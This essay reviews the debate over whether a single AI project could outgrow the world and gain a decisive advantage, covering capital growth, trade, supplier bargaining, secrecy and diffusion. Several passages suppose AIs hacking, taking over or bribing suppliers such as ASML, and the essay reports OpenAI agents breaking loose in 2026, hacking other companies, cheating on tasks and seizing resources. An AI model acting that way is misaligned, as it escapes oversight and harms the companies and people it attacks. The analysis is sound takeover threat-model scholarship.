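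Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output of about $100 trillion. No company could buy more than half of that, so it would have to build its own. He assumes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion by the end of that period, more than everyone else has. But Davidson estimates that just after AGI, the doubling time would be about a year. The same growth would then take nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly on AI throughout.

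The doublings don't all have to take a month. One reader pointed out that the first could take about 2.4 months if the pace kept rising, doubling with every three doublings of capital. The total would still be roughly nine months.

Davidson later added a note that makes the company's chances look better. He had measured time from AGI, but he now thinks it should be measured from the end of the burst of AI software improvement that might follow AGI. Until that burst ends, the leader's AIs are better than anyone else's and can speed up its work on robots. Afterwards, a rival can obtain AIs that are about as good, and if the rest of the world still has more factories, it will also learn more from running them. The company therefore needs its fast-copying machines by the end of the burst, which gives it longer to develop them.

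In the discussion that led to this change, Davidson described the most plausible version as a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double monthly at first, then faster. Without that acceleration, six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. After building a simple model of the race, he said he would still bet against the company on economic grounds, but by less than before.

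### Trading first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued in the same discussion that the company could get there by trading. It would sell drugs, games, films, software and advice, and spend the money on raw materials and on workers to build new industrial technology, which it would keep. It would do this until it had a robot economy that could sustain itself and double quickly. Once that economy was large enough, the company would outgrow the rest of the world and money would hardly matter to it.

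This is the best reply to "Dreams of Autarky" so far, because it accepts Hanson's point that specialists who trade currently outproduce isolated groups. The company therefore trades for as long as it needs to. As Yudkowsky noted, a machine can make most of itself and still need a few parts from outside. The company would buy fewer of these parts with each generation. Its suppliers would have little reason to object, since each sale would be profitable.

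In Kokotajlo's fastest version, superintelligent AIs design tiny self-copying machines, then run only the experiments they need, in perhaps thousands of hired laboratories around the world. He put the chance of this taking under three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

Davidson objected mainly that existing companies might charge for their help. The AI company would move fastest if it used ASML's knowledge and machines, so ASML could ask for a large share of the profits. If the offer was poor, ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company. Governments could also tax new factories in their countries. The AI company would still become very rich, but perhaps not richer than everyone else combined.

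Kokotajlo expected the AIs to find a way around ASML. They could break into its computers, take over the company against its will or bribe its staff to defect. They could also pay its suppliers to serve them instead and build their own machines in under six months. He added that ASML is about as close to a monopoly as any supplier gets, and that makers of robots and raw materials would find it much harder to hold out together.

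Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because chip companies already expect it and keep important knowledge on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. ASML's factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing those factories would take many months even with large efficiency gains. He thought many other suppliers in the chip industry would also be hard to replace, though less so than ASML.

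Kokotajlo and Davidson each described conditions under which the other would be right. Kokotajlo accepted that if a rival AI arrives within six months, ASML can wait, and the leader has to share. Davidson conceded that ASML would lose that option if the leader could keep everyone else from building comparable AI for years, perhaps by sabotage, and he called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. The outcome depends as much on how long the AI monopoly lasts as on how hard the machines are to build. Hanson considered dependence on suppliers in his essay but gave little attention to this kind of bargaining, in which a supplier's power to refuse one customer depends on how good its next-best customer is.

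### AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies have grown very fast but are still small compared with the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is about a thousandth of the $100 trillion of world output in Davidson's calculation. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they call this extrapolation very naive.

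Revenue also overstates how much these companies produce. World output counts value added, which excludes what a company pays others for its inputs, and AI companies pay others a great deal. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure just to develop future models. The combined total also mixes two accounting methods, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price while OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye).

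Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show how much it relies on outside companies. Kahn notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centers and chips that run its models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue but still made an operating loss, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones.

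That $895 billion is close to the $1 trillion that Davidson's imaginary company starts with. But Davidson's company owns machines that make more machines, while Anthropic has promised to pay other companies for computing over many years, and a data center cannot build another data center. Anthropic needs investors' money and its customers' continued business to keep those promises.

This is consistent with Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the company would also spend its early years selling software and buying everything physical. At some point it would start to make a growing share of its own chips, power equipment and robots. Anthropic's spending still goes overwhelmingly to suppliers, which shows that this later stage has not begun.

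### China's chips as a partial test

China offers some evidence of what happens when a large economy loses access to one important input. It produces about a fifth of world output and has abundant energy, but US export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, has to rely largely on what Chinese industry can make.

Cottier and Bye (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They estimated its power capacity from rooftop cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales. The site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.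 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

China's chip production fits Hanson's view of how inputs depend on one another. Plentiful electricity cannot make up for scarce chips, and increasing the supply of one chip component soon exposes a shortage elsewhere. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold, which cancels much of Huawei's gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by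 2030.

But China also rents foreign computing over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. One site is therefore better evidence about Huawei's chips than about how much computing Chinese companies can use, and being able to rent abroad may weaken the incentive to build at home. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers prefer Western chips partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

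China also did not choose when the controls arrived, and its own industry was not ready for them. A company following Kokotajlo's plan would keep buying from suppliers until it no longer needed to. People are doing most of the rebuilding in China, which takes years, while Kokotajlo's plan depends on AIs that could do similar work in months.

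## Would a leading project's advances stay its own?

A project that buys its chips and power from others can still pull ahead if nobody else can match its AI. In *Wrapping Up* (7 December 2008), where he called locality the sticking point, Hanson argued that whether this happens depends on how AI systems improve. He called a system's most important and least modular features its "architecture" and its many small, modular features its "content". In a translation program, for example, the general method for translating sentences would be architecture, and each dictionary entry would be content.

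Hanson pictured a large community of AI developers with paying customers, in which most developers follow common architectural standards and share content. Their systems improve mainly by accumulating more of this content. Such an industry might grow very fast, but a single project could hardly get far ahead of the others, because they all draw on the same growing pool of content.

A local takeoff therefore needs powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Hanson imagined twenty, each doubling a system's effectiveness and giving the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this "nowhere near enough" for the scenario he took Yudkowsky to be describing.

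That verdict depends on how Hanson read the scenario. He understood Yudkowsky to require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, which would take at least 67 doublings. Yudkowsky said he needed two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, which would take at most about twenty.

Hanson also doubted that the insights existed. In AI research he had seen many variations on a few recycled architectures, and systems with too little content, which academics had little incentive to provide. In the 2011 debate he cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Its architecture was simple and elegant, but it soon stopped improving, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. Lenat then built Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that after fifteen years Cyc still seemed to work less well than Eurisko.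 Hanson said that nobody knew how much knowledge would be enough.

Hanson also said that evening that a Silicon Valley software company accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because it learns its rivals' secrets the same way. He thought secrecy usually did more harm than good, except for technology with a strong and immediate military use. Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs. This strategy makes sense because a project that reads everyone's papers and publishes none of its own has access to more ideas than anyone else.

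### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI lab DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It used a single neural network and no human games, and it surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. Centuries of accumulated Go knowledge were the sort of content that Hanson expected to matter, but DeepMind discarded it all and got a stronger player. The lab also did this without components from a large market of suppliers. The improvement was fast even though the program did not redesign itself. Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach.

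Hanson replied that DeepMind had found one more simple, general tool. Programmers already had several, such as sorting methods and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks. Most software solves problems by combining many simple tools, and the hard part is managing the combinations. He therefore doubted that finding the last missing tool would let a team take off. He wrote that the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest systems turned out to be.

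Go suits self-teaching unusually well, because the rules determine exactly who has won and a program needs nothing else from outside. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn to play it well. AlphaGo Zero shows that a small team can make a large body of human expertise unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence about how long such a team stays ahead. Yudkowsky suggested that if nobody else could build the program, this was because of Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas. A rich competitor could eventually buy comparable chips and hire people with that skill.

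### Gradual progress and private leads

Four months later the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the world gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already change the world enormously. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" growth is about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate.

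Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that an almost finished technology can have almost no effect. An hour before physicists started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their reactor was nearly good enough. A later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%, up from 30%.

Gradual growth in world output does not rule out control by a single project. In his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world. He argued that a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough for conquest during the industrial era, so at ten to a hundred times the pace, a lead of about four months to three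 years should be enough. The project could use everyone else's published ideas along with its own secret ones, so it would not have to out-invent them all combined.

Kokotajlo soon found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 10 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival starts gaining 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

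He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Published research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally, and if most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the gap in seconds shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

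One reader asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo said it might. But the original argument still fails. If a thirty-year lead at the old pace meant 300 secret ideas, a project that starts with 30 still has to find 270 more that its rivals don't find. How easily it can do this depends on its share of all research. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share.

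He also reported that Christiano agreed a major power might pull ahead in this way, but not a company. Kokotajlo answered that small organizations often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it.

### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stand now

Hanson's position has hardly changed. In the later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade, probably sometime in the next few centuries. He thinks growth was steady in the past because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. A local takeoff would need an innovation, or a rapid series of them, that was not tiny on that scale.

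Yudkowsky has revised his views more. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity AI needs to start generalizing and how much it improves with more computing power. He took this as a sign that reality was more extreme than the position he had defended against Hanson. But he concluded that developers might reach somewhat superhuman AI without any recursive self-improvement, and that the world might stay at that stage for a while.

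This revision seems to help Hanson's case on locality. If an AI's ability comes mainly from running a simple design on more computers, a rival with enough money can do the same, whereas a lead that rested on a secret insight would be harder to copy.

Yudkowsky still expects a rapid final step. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, and still uses AlphaGo Zero as an example. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI broke loose in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. Swarms of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They look more like a workforce inside one company than the single mind imagined in 2008, but such a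 workforce could still give that company a large lead.

### The 2008 claims and language models

Evidence from language models has settled some of the old arguments. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was plainly right about Cyc, since today's leading systems don't need its hand-built knowledge. But Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. Language models get most of their knowledge from text that millions of people wrote, and a model with the same design but trained on little text would be of little use. Hanson did not foresee that one system could absorb so much of this content at once.

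Hanson predicted in "Dreams of Autarky" that software would become collectively smart long before anyone built a single module with broad abilities, and this prediction has held up badly. A single language model can pass a Turing test, write software and answer medical questions, and companies adapt the same general model to many trades. This removes one obstacle to a local takeoff, because a project no longer needs thousands of specialized software suppliers to cover a wide range of work.

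Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs could not trade what they learn has also held up poorly. Most leading language models are variations on one published design, the transformer, so an improvement to one often works in another. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Two models may represent an apple quite differently, but this hardly matters when one can learn from the other's written answers.

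News of an advance can also help followers. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph showing that performance rose with the computing used for each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques.

However, distillation passes on only what a model does, not the chips it runs on or the methods its developers used to train it. A rival also needs access to the stronger model. Yudkowsky was wrong about a barrier between minds, but a company can still block distillation by keeping its best model to itself.

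### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Comparing public models can show how quickly followers match a leader's releases, but it misses any advances the leader has kept private. Outsiders may also learn late what is happening inside a company. The OpenAI agents began breaking loose in May, but according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the company gave only a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse. A company might keep a useful discovery private for at least as long.

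Even a stolen secret takes time to use. Kokotajlo pointed out in a 2019 essay that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also noted that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. He expected an AI project to leak much less than a whole national economy.

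One reader of the essay objected that companies get much of their technology by trading for other people's private innovations, so a project that refused to trade would fall behind those that did. Kokotajlo accepted that in a fast-growing economy a secretive project's funding would shrink relative to everyone else's, and so would its lead. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the whole AI economy and spending the money on its own secret project.

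A private lead would matter more if the leader's own AI sped up its research.

Suppose a rival starts three months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the rival needs fifteen more months to reach the leader's current position. This assumes that only the leader benefits from its advances. Anthropic sells its coding agents, so other developers can use much of the same help, and the gap would then grow more slowly or not at all.

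### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about what would happen at much higher speeds. Davidson thinks technological diffusion, the spread of know-how to others, is the strongest objection to his own argument that a leading country could outgrow the world. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth. He tentatively expects a great deal of diffusion by default, because AI is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, German workers would build new robots in German factories with guidance from American AI systems, and the robots and much of the know-how would then be in Germany.

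To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enrich both the American seller and the foreign buyer, because the buyer's country learns something from each sale that helps it catch up. Davidson therefore thinks only a large, well-coordinated effort could stop diffusion, though he says this is the part of his essay he is least certain about.

Kokotajlo replied that people leak, spy and copy at a human pace. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as before to take a product apart and learn to make it. A six-month lead would then equal fifty years of progress at today's pace. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would hold the secrets and a human spy could not join their team.

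Davidson asked why invention should speed up more than copying. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself, and would have AI help as well. The answer matters enormously. Suppose copying a product now takes a year and the leader's progress becomes a hundred times faster:

| Increase in copying speed | Time needed to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 100 years |
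| 10 times | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 year |

The two then realized that Davidson had been assuming other countries would have powerful AI, whether American, Chinese or their own, while Kokotajlo had been assuming that only the leader had superintelligence. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a comparable AI workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

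Davidson conceded in turn that during a very fast burst of AI progress, he estimated, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. A German company using Chinese AI that was six months old might well copy too slowly. Hiring more engineers would not close such a gap because, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

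The remaining dispute is about timing. Davidson thinks followers could have time to catch up if building the new industrial economy takes many years after the burst of software progress ends. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial stages to overlap, so the leader would already control most of the useful machinery by then. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives better than even odds that an explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the other researcher in that debate, puts the chance at about 20%.

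How far a leader's advances spread also depends on what it chooses to sell. Davidson pointed out that if several American companies compete, German firms should be able to buy AI good enough to copy American products. A single company that had developed those products itself would have good reason to forbid customers from using its AI this way. Kokotajlo expects such a company to keep its best AI and sell the second best. Today's developers cannot easily withhold their best AI for long, because they need the revenue. A company that could earn as much by using its AI privately would have much less reason to let anyone else use it.
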